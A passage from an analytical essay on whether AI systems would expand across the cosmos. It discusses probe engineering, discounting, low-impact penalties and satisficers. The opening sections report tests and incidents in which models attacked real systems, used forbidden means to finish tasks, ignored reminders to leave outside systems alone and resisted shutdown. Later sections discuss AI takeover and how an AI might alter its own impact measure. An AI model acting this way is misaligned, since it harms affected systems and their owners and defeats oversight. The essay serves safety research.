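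There are reasons not to rely too heavily on Anthropic's conclusion about motive. The company was assessing its own models, although it has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It admits that in July it trusted Claude's statements about its beliefs too much. A goal unrelated to a hacking exercise might also not show up in the transcripts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They saw similar results in models from other companies. This supports the finding of recklessness, but it doesn't show that the models had any goal beyond solving the challenge.

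### From assigned tasks to the cosmos

Controlled experiments and real incidents involving models from several companies now provide strong evidence that AI systems use forbidden means to complete assigned tasks. There is much less evidence that they gather more resources than their tasks require. In the closest incident, one of AISI's agents left accounts and other materials online, which later agents found and used, but these were for the same challenge.

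This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a surplus would have been useless in most of the tests. Once a model has covered a shortfall of 500 credits, for example, it has no use for another 500. A more revealing experiment would give the model a task where extra resources could always improve the result, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, and record when it stopped acquiring resources.

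None of these rates measures how likely an AI is to take over galaxies. If a model takes a shortcut in 5 percent of office tasks, it doesn't follow that it has a 5 percent chance of trying to take over the world. In Thorstad's terms, the results support pursuit but not catastrophic pursuit. Good behavior in these tests is also limited evidence about a superintelligence, because a model, like the pi calculator, might behave well only while people can switch it off.

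It isn't clear that more capable models behave worse. The three most capable models resisted shutdown the most in Schlatter and colleagues' basic test. But when Anthropic simulated a situation like the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes in training caused at least part of the improvement. If so, developers can reduce this behavior, though 30 percent is still high. Both newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so their rate in real situations could be lower.

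An AI far more capable than today's might expand across the cosmos without goals of its own, if it recklessly pursued a never-ending task that someone gave it. It would also have to keep working on the task for millions of years, whereas the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Even over those hours, the task had a more lasting influence on Mythos 5 than a limit on how to pursue it. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to leave outside systems alone, the model stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time if it had taken three more turns since.

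## How far could an AI expand, and what would it cost?

An AI that pursued a goal for millions of years might never leave the solar system if space travel used up more resources than it brought in. Bostrom argues that it would bring in vastly more. A singleton with mature technology could use matter and energy for almost anything, and to get them from other stars it would need to launch only one successful self-replicating probe, which would build others from whatever it found at its destination. With so little needed up front, expansion would be worthwhile even if each extra star helped only slightly. The probes' machinery would then fill a growing sphere around the home planet until the expansion of the universe carried everything else out of reach.

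Probes that copy themselves would greatly reduce what an AI has to build at home. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, and building a probe for each of them at home would take an enormous industry. But if every probe builds two more, 38 rounds of copying produce enough for them all. The argument assumes that probes can cross such distances and work when they arrive. It also assumes that distant resources would help the AI, which may not be true if its goal is limited or it heavily discounts the future.

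Growth would be very uneven because matter comes in clumps. If a sphere's radius grows steadily, the volume it adds each year increases in proportion to t², where t is the time elapsed, but resources follow this pattern only where matter is evenly spread. Bostrom expects bursts of growth as probes reach nearby planets and stars. The Milky Way is roughly a flat disc, so the yearly gain would increase only in proportion to t while probes filled it. Bursts would return as probes reached the nearest galaxies, and the yearly gain would increase in proportion to t² at distances over which galaxies are evenly spread. Growth would fall to zero as the remaining galaxies moved out of reach.

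At half the speed of light, a probe would reach the nearest star in less than ten years and cross the Milky Way in about 200,000. It would need about five million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. An AI could increase its power supply about 100-billion-fold by filling the Milky Way, but it would then have to wait millions of years for the next large gain.

### What a launch would take

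*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the most detailed plan. It assumes that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task people can do. Machines would first set up one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet. They would turn the metal into solar collectors orbiting the Sun, which would supply power for more mining. Because this growth is exponential, the machines would take Mercury apart in about 31 years, and the collectors would surround the Sun in a formation called a Dyson swarm.

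The swarm would power launchers that fire probes straight at other galaxies. The probes wouldn't stop at stars on the way, because a longer trip through nearly empty space takes more time but hardly any more energy. Each would carry a rocket for braking and a replicator, the part that copies itself. Armstrong and Sandberg give the replicator a mass of 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighing about a gram can grow into an oak tree that makes more acorns. On arrival, the replicator would build another swarm and send probes to the stars of its new galaxy.

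The number of galaxies that probes can reach depends on their speed and on whether they can maintain it. The expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes. Armstrong and Sandberg model coasting probes, while *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) considers spacecraft that maintain their speed, for instance by stopping along the way and accelerating again. Spacecraft that always travel at half the speed of light get half as far as light, so they can reach (1/2)³, or one eighth, as many galaxies.

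| Launch speed, compared with light | Braking rocket | Mass at launch | Time for the swarm to power all launches | Galaxies reached by coasting | Galaxies reached at constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 35 tons | 30 minutes | 116 million | 2.5 billion |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 15 tons | 6 hours | 762 million | 10 billion |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 2.3 hours | 4.1 billion | 19 billion |

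(The two counts also differ because Ord uses a higher estimate of how many galaxies there are.)

The six-hour figure is this low only because the swarm is already built. Launching all the fission probes takes about 10²⁹ joules. Ord estimates that humanity controls about 12 trillion watts, which would take roughly 300 million years to supply that much energy. But Bostrom's argument requires only one successful probe. Accelerating a single 5-kilogram probe to 99 percent of the speed of light, and making its antimatter, would take about three days of humanity's present energy use if no energy were wasted.

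### How much is within reach

By Ord's calculations, the reachable universe extends 16.5 billion light-years in every direction and contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those we can currently observe. We see the others only because their light left them long ago. Travelers moving at a constant speed would reach half of the galaxies they could ever reach within 30 billion years and 99 percent within 100 billion, when many stars would still be burning.

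Much of the matter in the region may be useless even to a superintelligence. About 98 percent of it is dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread thinly between galaxies. The region still contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

Distance also limits what an AI could do with these resources. A probe could travel to the edge of the reachable universe, but nothing it made or learned there could come back. The AI could get results home only from galaxies within half that distance, about 2 billion of them. This weakens Bostrom's argument that an AI interested only in its home planet would use the whole cosmos to compute better ways of running that planet.

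An AI that wants a single answer might gain little from even those 2 billion galaxies. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the same energy could in principle support a trillion times as much computation as today. One galaxy that waited until then to compute might do as much as a billion galaxies that had to send in their results before cosmic expansion cut them off. Some physicists have questioned this strategy of waiting, and Ord treats the figure as an upper limit because it may be impossible to build hardware that works at such low temperatures. But an AI that valued digits of pi wherever they were calculated would gain from every galaxy, since each could wait and compute on its own.

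These limits come from the standard model of cosmology, in which a constant density of dark energy keeps accelerating the expansion of the universe. If the acceleration stopped, an AI could eventually reach any number of galaxies, though it would probably meet other civilizations on the way. If dark energy grew stronger, it might tear galaxies apart before the AI could use them.

### The cost of waiting

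The radius of the reachable universe shrinks by about one light-year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so a small percentage change in the radius changes the volume by about three times as much:

share lost ≈ 3 × delay in years / 16.5 billion

The month and year in this table come from the formula, and the longer delays are Ord's figures:

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
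|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 part in 66 billion |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5.5 billion |
| 1 million years | 1 part in 5,000 |
| 100 million years | 1 part in 50 |
| 1 billion years | About a fifth |
| 10 billion years | About four fifths |
| 150 billion years | All but about 55 galaxies, which gravity holds together with ours |

Delaying expansion by a year would lose about three galaxies, and a month's delay would lose a quarter of a galaxy on average. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counted the lives that people could have lived during the delay. If computers simulated human minds using the energy of the roughly 10¹³ stars in our supercluster, they could support about 10³⁸ lives per century. A year's delay would therefore mean about 10³⁶ fewer lives, and a month's delay nearly 10³⁵ fewer. If everyone were biological, with 10 billion people around each star, the figures would be about 10²¹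 and 10²⁰.

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety first, even though these numbers seem to be a reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would use up less than 1 percent of their lifetime. Waiting that long would be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point. Someone who counts only people now alive has more reason to hurry, since those people would have to survive long enough to benefit.

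The same reasoning applies to an AI that wants as many galaxies as possible. It should wait a year if this would raise its chance of success by even one part in 5 billion, so a patient singleton might test its probes for a very long time. It would lose little by letting the stars burn in the meantime, because starlight carries away less than 0.1 percent of their mass. Matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as light, so an AI that learned to exploit this could get far more energy from the remains of a star than the star had radiated.

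### What might go wrong on the way

Nobody has built a self-replicating spacecraft or sent anything to another star, let alone another galaxy. But some of the assumptions in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan could be very wrong without changing the conclusion. For example, if the replicator had to weigh 500 tons instead of 30 grams, the launches would take up to 11,400 years instead of six hours, which is still very short compared with the journey.

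Braking allows much less room for error. A rocket has to carry fuel to slow down its remaining fuel, so the mass it needs rises exponentially with its speed. To deliver 30 grams, a fission rocket braking from half the speed of light must start with a mass of about 31 tons, a million times its payload. If its exhaust were half as fast, that ratio would be squared, and the rocket would need a mass of about 32 million tons. To brake from 99 percent of the speed of light, a fission rocket would have to be heavier than Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg mention alternatives that need less fuel, such as a magnetic sail that pushes against the target galaxy's magnetic field, but leave them out of their calculations.

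The other serious danger is dust. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a grain weighing little more than a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a collision with anything larger would destroy the probe. The number of probes an AI must launch for one to survive the trip is:

R = exp(d × A × ρ)

Here d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ (rho) is the density of dangerous grains. For the longest journeys, R is about 31, so Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending 40 probes to each galaxy. If dangerous grains were ten times as common, R would be 31 to the tenth power, or several hundred trillion probes per galaxy. The swarm would need about 5 billion years to launch them all.

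An AI could respond by sending slower probes. For these, R is less than 2, so ten times as much dust would raise it to at most about 1,000. However, these figures assume that a probe has a cross-section of only one square centimeter. A 15-ton fusion rocket that narrow and as dense as iron would be about 19 kilometers long. A real one would be much wider and would need shielding. An antimatter rocket would solve this problem, since it would weigh only about 80 grams when braking from half the speed of light. The plan therefore needs either antimatter rockets or effective shields, and an AI would have a long time to develop them.

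The AI would also want its probes to have the same goal when they arrived, perhaps billions of years later. Ord warns that a civilization's values could drift so far over such periods that something very different would replace it. Launching directly at every galaxy reduces this risk, because only about two generations of copying separate the first probes from the last. If each probe travelled only to the next star, crossing the Milky Way alone would take thousands of generations.

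### The silent sky

If expansion is feasible, someone may already have done it. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes traveling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago, but astronomers have found no trace of such probes. This puzzle, the Fermi paradox, is evidence against the prediction that AIs would expand, but only if many civilizations have been in a position to build such AIs.

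*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) estimates how few waves of expansion it would take to fill the universe. In its model, galaxies occasionally start a wave that moves at a fixed speed and prevents observers like us from arising wherever it goes. If waves travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, about one wave per million galaxies is enough to fill half of the universe by now. If they travel at nearly the speed of light, one per billion galaxies is enough.

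The number of launches depends on how many civilizations arise and what share of them launch probes. Suppose each group of a million galaxies had produced a million civilizations with powerful AI but no more than one launch. Then at most one such civilization in a million had expanded, which would be strong evidence against the idea that AIs with almost any goal do so. If each group had produced only one civilization or none, the silence would give us almost no evidence about AI. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) finds that if life on other planets typically develops on a timeline like Earth's, we shouldn't expect to have made contact. The silence would then be weak evidence about AIs' goals.

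Another possibility is that expansion is common but hasn't reached our region yet. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) assume that intelligent life requires several very unlikely steps in evolution. With n steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ, so if n is six, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most intelligent life should then appear in the distant future, on planets around long-lived stars, which makes humans look surprisingly early.

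Their explanation is that expanding civilizations eventually fill the universe, after which no new civilization can arise in empty space, so anyone who sees an empty sky must have appeared before then. We don't see these civilizations coming because they expand almost as fast as the light they give off. Even one expanding at half the speed of light would be halfway to Earth by the time light from the start of its expansion reached us.

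Hanson and colleagues estimate that such civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. If these estimates are right, an AI from Earth would get at most about 0.15 percent of the 20 billion galaxies in Ord's count. Even 100,000 galaxies are far more than one planet, so confining humanity to the Earth reserve would still destroy most of the future's value for someone who counts all future lives and expects humanity to settle space.

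These estimates are only as reliable as the model's assumptions. Kipping notes that other researchers forcefully challenged the theory of unlikely steps in 2025. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) points out that a mostly filled universe with an empty region around us is in tension with the cosmological principle, which holds that the universe is much the same everywhere on large scales. The model also assumes that humanity arrived at a typical time for a civilization that goes on to expand, although no one knows whether humanity will expand.

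Hanson and colleagues also assume that expansion visibly changes the galaxies it reaches. But *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that observations are evidence mainly against civilizations that use the energy of entire galaxies, and don't rule out machines that spread quietly. A patient AI would lose little by hiding its expansion. Ord describes how an expanding civilization could do this by delaying any visible activity in a galaxy until the light from it could no longer reach outsiders in time.

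### The first-mover problem

A lone AI would have almost no physical reason to hurry, but an AI with rivals might have reason to. Bostrom concedes that competitors may already have taken everything within reach of an AI that starts late. Distant civilizations could also limit an AI's expansion. Olson (2016) finds in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* that if we ever detected an expanding civilization, it would almost certainly restrict how far we could expand.

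Even so, an AI with distant rivals would lose very little by waiting a short time. Suppose a neighboring civilization is expanding toward us at nearly the speed of light, and an AI from Earth would expand at the same speed. For each year the AI waits, the two meet about half a light-year closer to Earth. If the AI's territory would have held 100,000 galaxies, with a radius of about 300 million light-years, it loses roughly 1 part in 200 million of that territory by waiting a year. This is nearly 30 times what it would lose without rivals.

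Rivals on Earth are a more urgent problem, because a lead of months could decide who reaches the nearest stars first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists races to grab resources in space among the challenges that rapid AI progress could bring, and recommends starting work now on a legal framework for claims to them. A head start matters less over longer distances if a later probe is faster. The distance at which it overtakes the first is:

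distance = head start × v₁v₂ / (v₂ − v₁)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the first and second probes as fractions of the speed of light. If the first travels at 80 percent of the speed of light and the second leaves ten years later at 99 percent, the second overtakes it after about 42 light-years. At 99 and 99.9 percent, with the same delay, the second overtakes the first after about 1,100 light-years, still a small part of the Milky Way. To secure the distant galaxies, the first mover would have to travel close to the maximum possible speed or stop its rivals from launching at all.

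Fear of a rival could make an AI expand even if it had little use for the galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine civilizations that would each be content to leave the universe alone but don't trust the others to do so. A dominant group might also send out "police probes" to stop dissidents from escaping to places where nobody could ever catch them.

Two rival AIs might both expand even if both would prefer that neither did. Suppose each values a future in which both hold back at 10 units and one in which both expand at 8. An AI that expands alone gets 9, and one that holds back while the other expands gets 0. If p is the probability that the other holds back, an AI expects 10p units from holding back and 9p + 8(1 − p) from expanding, so it will hold back only if p is greater than 8/9, or about 89 percent. It would be hard to be that confident, because a 5-kilogram probe is easy to hide,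 and a signal would have to travel a very long way to catch up with one moving at nearly the speed of light.

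## Would an AI with a limited goal still expand?

Most of the AIs in arguments about cosmic expansion have goals with no upper limit. An AI that wants to compute as many digits of pi as possible can always use another galaxy. But an AI might care about only one planet, want a fixed number of things, or care little about anything after next year. If a superintelligence would expand regardless of its final goal, these AIs would expand too.

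### Goals confined to one place

Bostrom thinks an AI that cared only about its home planet would still want distant resources for computing and defense. Each addition would help less than the one before, but he thinks the AI might keep expanding indefinitely because new resources would keep getting easier to acquire.

An AI whose goal concerns only its home planet has a use for at most about an eighth of the galaxies within reach. If it ran computations more than halfway to the edge of the reachable universe, the results could never get back to the planet. Guarding galaxies that far away wouldn't protect the planet either, because by the time a probe arrived, it would be too late for attackers to travel from there to the planet. The useful galaxies therefore lie within half the reachable radius, and a sphere of that size has one eighth of the volume.

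It might stop much sooner if expanding put the planet at risk. Bostrom notes that a singleton unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that could threaten it from within. Self-replicating probes could do this if the goals of distant copies changed and they came back as enemies. Suppose that running the planet perfectly is worth 1 unit, and that an AI with n stars falls short of this by 0.001/n. Each star also adds a one in a million chance that a hostile copy returns and destroys everything. The AI will then choose the number of stars that minimizes its expected loss, which is roughly:

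0.001/n + 0.000001 × n

This is lowest when n is about 32, so the AI would leave nearly all of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars alone. If the risk per star were one in a trillion, the AI would take about 32,000 stars.

Staying small could also be dangerous. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI with something to defend until the end of time might want the universe's resources in case aliens arrive millions of years from now. An AI whose goal concerns only its home planet would have to weigh that danger against the danger from its own probes. Bostrom's argument gives it a reason to expand, but even a small risk from the probes could outweigh that reason.

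### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom also imagines an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely sure it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specifications, so it could keep running tests and gathering resources for more. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about an AI that wants only to paint one particular car red. It could keep checking that the car was red, and build defenses to stop anyone from ever painting it blue.

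Bostrom's argument assumes that getting more resources has "no relevant cost to the agent". To see how much depends on this, suppose that success is worth 1 unit, the AI starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having made a mistake, and each test reduces that chance to a tenth. The first test is worth 0.0009 units, the second 0.00009, and so on. The AI stops when the next test would cost more than it is worth:

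| Cost of each test, in units | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | The AI never stops |
| 1 trillionth | 9 |
| 1 millionth | 3 |
| 1 thousandth | 0 |

Even a penalty of a trillionth of a unit per test limits the AI to nine tests, and counting 32 paperclips nine times wouldn't require the resources of a second star.

The effort has to be something the AI itself wants to avoid. An AI that cares only about its paperclips has no reason to save energy, because it has nothing else to use the energy for. Developers would have to make a dislike of effort part of the goal and count the effort of any machines the AI builds, or it could leave the testing to them. The same dislike of effort would stop the home-planet AI. If the effort for each star counted against its goal by a millionth of a unit, it would stop at about 32 stars even if its probes were perfectly safe.

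Another approach removes the agent's desire for certainty. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* studies agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target. If the target is 32 paperclips, a fair gamble between 0 and 64 is good enough, so the agent has no reason to keep counting its paperclips to be more certain. But it also has no reason to avoid filling a galaxy with machinery, as long as the expected number of paperclips stays at 32. Its designers would need to add something that made it prefer plans that involve less expansion.

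Real AIs may want many things at once. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a preference that can be satisfied to a diver's need for oxygen, which stops mattering once there is enough. If an AI has even one preference that is never fully satisfied, they argue, it will want to spend all the remaining resources on it. If an AI has ten preferences, each with an independent 90 percent chance of having a limit, the chance that all ten have limits is only about 35 percent.

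An AI with many preferences is also more likely to have one that opposes expansion, such as a dislike of disturbing other worlds. Whether it expands would then depend on which preference is stronger. Even a limited goal could require a lot of expansion, since an AI might be satisfied only when it has a whole galaxy.

Some limited wants would take few resources to satisfy now. In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposes that developers consider satisfying such wants to give AIs less reason to work against developers. The essay warns that this won't work indefinitely, because once AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity, even those with easily satisfied wants would still be at high risk of taking control. An AI might take control to make sure it kept getting what it wanted, but it could then have little reason to expand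 beyond Earth.

### Impatient goals

Bostrom argues that impatience wouldn't stop an expansion once it was under way, because it shrinks the costs and gains of a future launch alike. He adds that this is true "modulo a constant factor", and that factor matters a great deal. An AI uses resources when a probe leaves but gains nothing until it arrives, so the factor depends on the length of the trip. If the AI discounts the future by 1 percent a year, the share of the gain that counts at launch after a trip of T years is:

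e^(−0.01 × T)

At half the speed of light, this gives:

| Destination | Length of trip | Share of the gain that counts at launch |
|---|---|---|
| The nearest star | 8.5 years | 92 percent |
| A star 345 light-years away | 690 years | 0.1 percent |
| Andromeda | 5 million years | e^(−50,000), or about 1 part in 10^21,700 |

If each probe brings in 1,000 times the resources it uses, the AI will find trips of up to about 345 light-years worthwhile. Even if that multiple were 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, the limit would be only about 9,200 light-years, far short of Andromeda, which is about 2.5 million light-years away.

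This AI could still fill the Milky Way. Each star it reaches is usually only a few years' travel from the next, so another launch looks about as worthwhile as the first. Bostrom's reply therefore works for neighboring stars but not for distant galaxies, which have few stars between them to serve as stepping stones. Even if a probe to Andromeda brought in 10⁴⁰ times the resources it used, the AI would launch it only if it discounted the future by less than about 0.002 percent a year.

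A deadline would limit expansion even more. An AI that wanted as many digits of pi as possible within a century could reach stars up to 50 light-years away, again travelling at half the speed of light. If it needed the digits at home by then, it could use only stars within about 33 light-years, because the signals would need time to return. In a blog post on whether an AI could survive without people, AI Impacts, a research group, notes that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to control as many resources as possible. The author doesn't think it is obvious that a transformative AI would have long-term goals.

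### Penalties for changing the world

Developers could also try to limit an AI's effect on the world directly, whatever else it wanted. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose giving it this utility function:

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the assigned goal and has an upper limit, which we can set at 1. R measures how much the AI changes the world, compared with a world in which nobody managed to switch it on, and μ (mu) sets the weight of the penalty for this change. If doing nothing scores 0, the AI will reject any plan for which μR is greater than 1, because u can't be large enough to offset the penalty. That should rule out filling galaxies with computers, as long as R can grow large enough. The penalty also addresses the argument about 32 paperclips, because the AI wouldn't change much of the world to remove the last trillionth of its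 doubt.

R is hard to measure because every action changes the future a little, and a small change can decide a close election. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore look for changes that someone could predict in advance. One proposal uses billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io. The AI would have to keep the probabilities of these facts close to what they would have been without it. They hope that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of these probabilities. Another proposal measures how much evidence someone would need, perhaps 50 years later, to tell whether the AI had ever run.

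Either measure might miss an expansion into space. A 5-kilogram probe on its way to Andromeda needn't affect the air pressure in Dhaka, and after 50 years it would be almost undetectable. Five million years later, it could begin to rebuild a galaxy. To prevent this, either measure would have to include distant places and very late times.

Armstrong and Levinstein discuss other problems. Developers could start with a high μ, so that the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI becomes useful. But the range between useless and dangerous might be so narrow that they would skip over it in one step. The AI also calculates R itself, so it might be able to change the calculation if its designers defined R carelessly. And several AIs could have a large combined impact even if each has a low impact alone.

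The last problem may also offer a way to get useful work from such AIs. Suppose we need to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI supplies the horizontal coordinate and another supplies the vertical one, each caring only about what happens if the other is switched off. Neither expects its number to change anything, because the laser would miss without the other number, but together they deflect the asteroid. This fails if the AIs can move around and notice each other. For such cases, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that an AI might learn general ideas like "don't fill the universe with self-replicating probes", but they admit that it is hard to ensure an AI applies such ideas correctly in new situations.

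Later researchers have kept the basic approach. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes methods that penalize an AI for departing from a baseline, often what would happen if it took no action. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, still find low impact hard to define formally. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), existing measures work only in fairly simple environments such as grid worlds, partly because they require the state of the environment to be observable. Even a perfect formula wouldn't solve the training problem. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) expresses hope for AIs that make some paperclips and then stop, but points out that describing this motivation doesn't tell anyone how to put it into an AI. A penalty would prevent expansion if it worked as intended,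 but nobody yet knows how to make it work in a superintelligence.

### AIs that settle for good enough

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough, while a maximizer always looks for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace the idea of building satisficers to Herbert Simon's 1956 work. A satisficer whose goal is an expected nine paperclips should accept a plan that has a 90 percent chance of making ten.

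In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argues that such an agent could easily become dangerous. If an agent can rewrite itself, it can reach its target by turning into a maximizer, since for any utility function U:

E[U given that the agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U given that the agent satisfices U]

Turning into a maximizer might also be simpler than making a complicated plan. A commenter gives an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer to reach its goal. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, or 10 if she refuses the 9. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected number before the toss is 8.5. If she rewrites herself as a maximizer, she will hold out for the 10, which raises the expected number to 9.

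Yudkowsky uses a version of this argument against people who hope for easygoing AIs. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he argues that building a maximizer is one way to get a good-enough result, so a lazy AI might build a successor that isn't lazy. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, he and Soares compare such an AI to a lazy person who sees a chance to create a hard-working servant. Even if the person doesn't mind work very much, creating the servant may be about as easy as doing the job.

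If an ordinary plan meets the target, a satisficer has no reason to prefer one that involves a maximizer, even if that plan is about as easy. Its choice will depend on how it searches and which acceptable plan it finds first. Sally's case is different because she couldn't reach her target otherwise, though she could have planned in advance to refuse the 9 without rewriting herself. Building a successor might also be a bad risk for the AI, because it would have to give the successor the right goal. The argument is strongest for very difficult tasks, such as curing cancer, because building a more capable AI might be the easiest way to do them.

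Designers could try to rule out the dangerous plans. In *Defining a limited satisficer*, Armstrong suggests that a safe satisficer shouldn't effectively help a maximizer with the same goal, and shouldn't have a large impact for a small gain. These requirements don't explain how to build an AI that meets them.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training could produce an AI with a limited goal. They expect any limit to be a "surface patch" that would fail once developers had pushed the AI to cure cancer or improve itself, because a mind that tries to achieve a goal has a simpler structure than one that tries only so hard. Yudkowsky's example is the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn. A version that gives away pawns when it is sure to win would need an extra rule. This is a good argument about how hard an AI will try within its task, but Stockfish doesn't try to do anything outside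 the game, and it doesn't need an extra rule to prevent that.

### Goals that favor leaving things alone

Some goals might themselves discourage expansion. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligent AI has a significant chance of causing human extinction, but he thinks people might design one to be humble, cautious and multilateral. Bostrom also says that someone could deliberately build a superintelligence that valued humility or had no interest in material things.

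Whether an AI with a limited goal would expand depends on exactly what that goal is. If its goal is not to disturb other galaxies itself, it will stay at home. If its goal is for as few galaxies as possible to be disturbed by anyone, it may send probes everywhere to stop others from settling them. It would then expand as far as an AI calculating digits of pi, although it would leave the stars unchanged.

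A direct ban on sending out probes would prevent expansion more reliably than a love of wilderness, as long as the AI couldn't get around it, for example by designing a probe and letting someone else launch it. Developers would also have to make the ban last for billions of years. In Anthropic's tests, a reminder to leave outside systems alone had lost much of its effect on Mythos 5 after three more turns.

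### Rivals and doubts about reality

An AI with a limited goal might behave very differently if it had rivals. In the discussion *Defining a proper satisficer*, one participant points out that a satisficer does little while its target is secure, but would use everything it has against an opponent trying to push it below the target. An AI with a target of 32 paperclips might therefore seize a thousand stars to protect them from an AI with the goal of eliminating all paperclips. Rivals could also make a limited AI more cautious. A commenter on Armstrong's post about satisficers suggests that a satisficer might make modest requests instead of trying to take over the world, because a takeover would provoke opposition and could fail.

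Bostrom mentions a stranger reason for caution. A superintelligence may think there is a significant chance that it lives in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence. Suppose that the simulators switch off any AI that tries to expand, and that nothing it gains in a simulation counts. If s is the probability that it is in a simulation, G is what it would gain by expanding in the real world, and L is what it would lose if the simulators switched it off, it will expand only if:

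(1 − s) × G > s × L

Let L be 1 unit. A pi calculator that could gain a billion units from real galaxies will expand unless it is more than 99.9999999 percent sure that it is in a simulation. The AI with 32 paperclips can gain at most 0.001 units, by removing its remaining doubt about the count, so a 0.1 percent chance of being in a simulation is enough to stop it. An AI with a limited goal has little to gain from expanding, so small risks of any kind can deter it.

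These figures depend on what the AI thinks the simulators want. If it thought they would reward expansion, it would have more reason to expand. Doubts about reality can also make an AI reckless. In the 2026 incidents, some Claude models kept attacking real systems partly because they had decided the internet was simulated.

### Is one expander enough?

Yudkowsky also argues that even if a hundred AIs were content to stay at home, the next one could still expand across the galaxies. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or another company would continue. Similarly, some people stop working after earning a million dollars, but others, such as Elon Musk, keep going.

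Suppose each powerful AI has an independent 1 percent chance of wanting to expand and being able to. Among 100 AIs, the chance that at least one would expand is about 63 percent. But the chances may not be independent. If all 100 came from similar training and had nearly the same goals, the chance that any would expand could be close to 1 percent.

The argument gets stronger over long periods. The reachable universe shrinks so slowly that an AI could start a million years late and still reach all but about 1 in 5,000 of the galaxies it could reach by starting now. If the chance of an expander appearing were 0.1 percent in each century, the chance of at least one appearing in a million years would be more than 99.99 percent. To keep the galaxies empty, someone would have to prevent expansion continuously or make it impossible.

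An international treaty to shut down the development of superintelligence everywhere, which Yudkowsky wants, might stop anyone from building a rival to a limited AI. A singleton could also do this. But a limited AI would be bad at stopping rivals because of the same features that make it safe. An AI with a penalty for changing the world couldn't police every laboratory on Earth, and Armstrong's requirements for a limited satisficer include not effectively resisting an AI with the opposite goal.

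Yudkowsky's reply also supports the conclusion that some AI will eventually fill the cosmos, which is different from the claim about final goals. That conclusion could be true even if most possible goals would not lead an AI to expand. The instrumental convergence thesis would then explain little of the expansion, and the number of attempts would explain more.

Taken one kind at a time, and ignoring what other AIs might do except where the table mentions rivals, the goals give these verdicts:

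| Goal | Would the AI expand? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| As much of something as possible, anywhere | Yes | Whether it can launch a successful probe |
| The best future for one planet | Probably to some stars, and to about an eighth of the reachable galaxies at most | Whether aliens or its own probes are the greater danger |
| A fixed number of things, with no cost of effort | Yes, to become slightly more certain | Whether expanding carries even a small risk |
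| A fixed number of things, with a small cost of effort | No | Whether the cost includes the work of machines it builds |
| As much as possible, discounted by 1 percent a year | Yes, across the Milky Way but probably not to other galaxies | The discount rate and the distance between stops |
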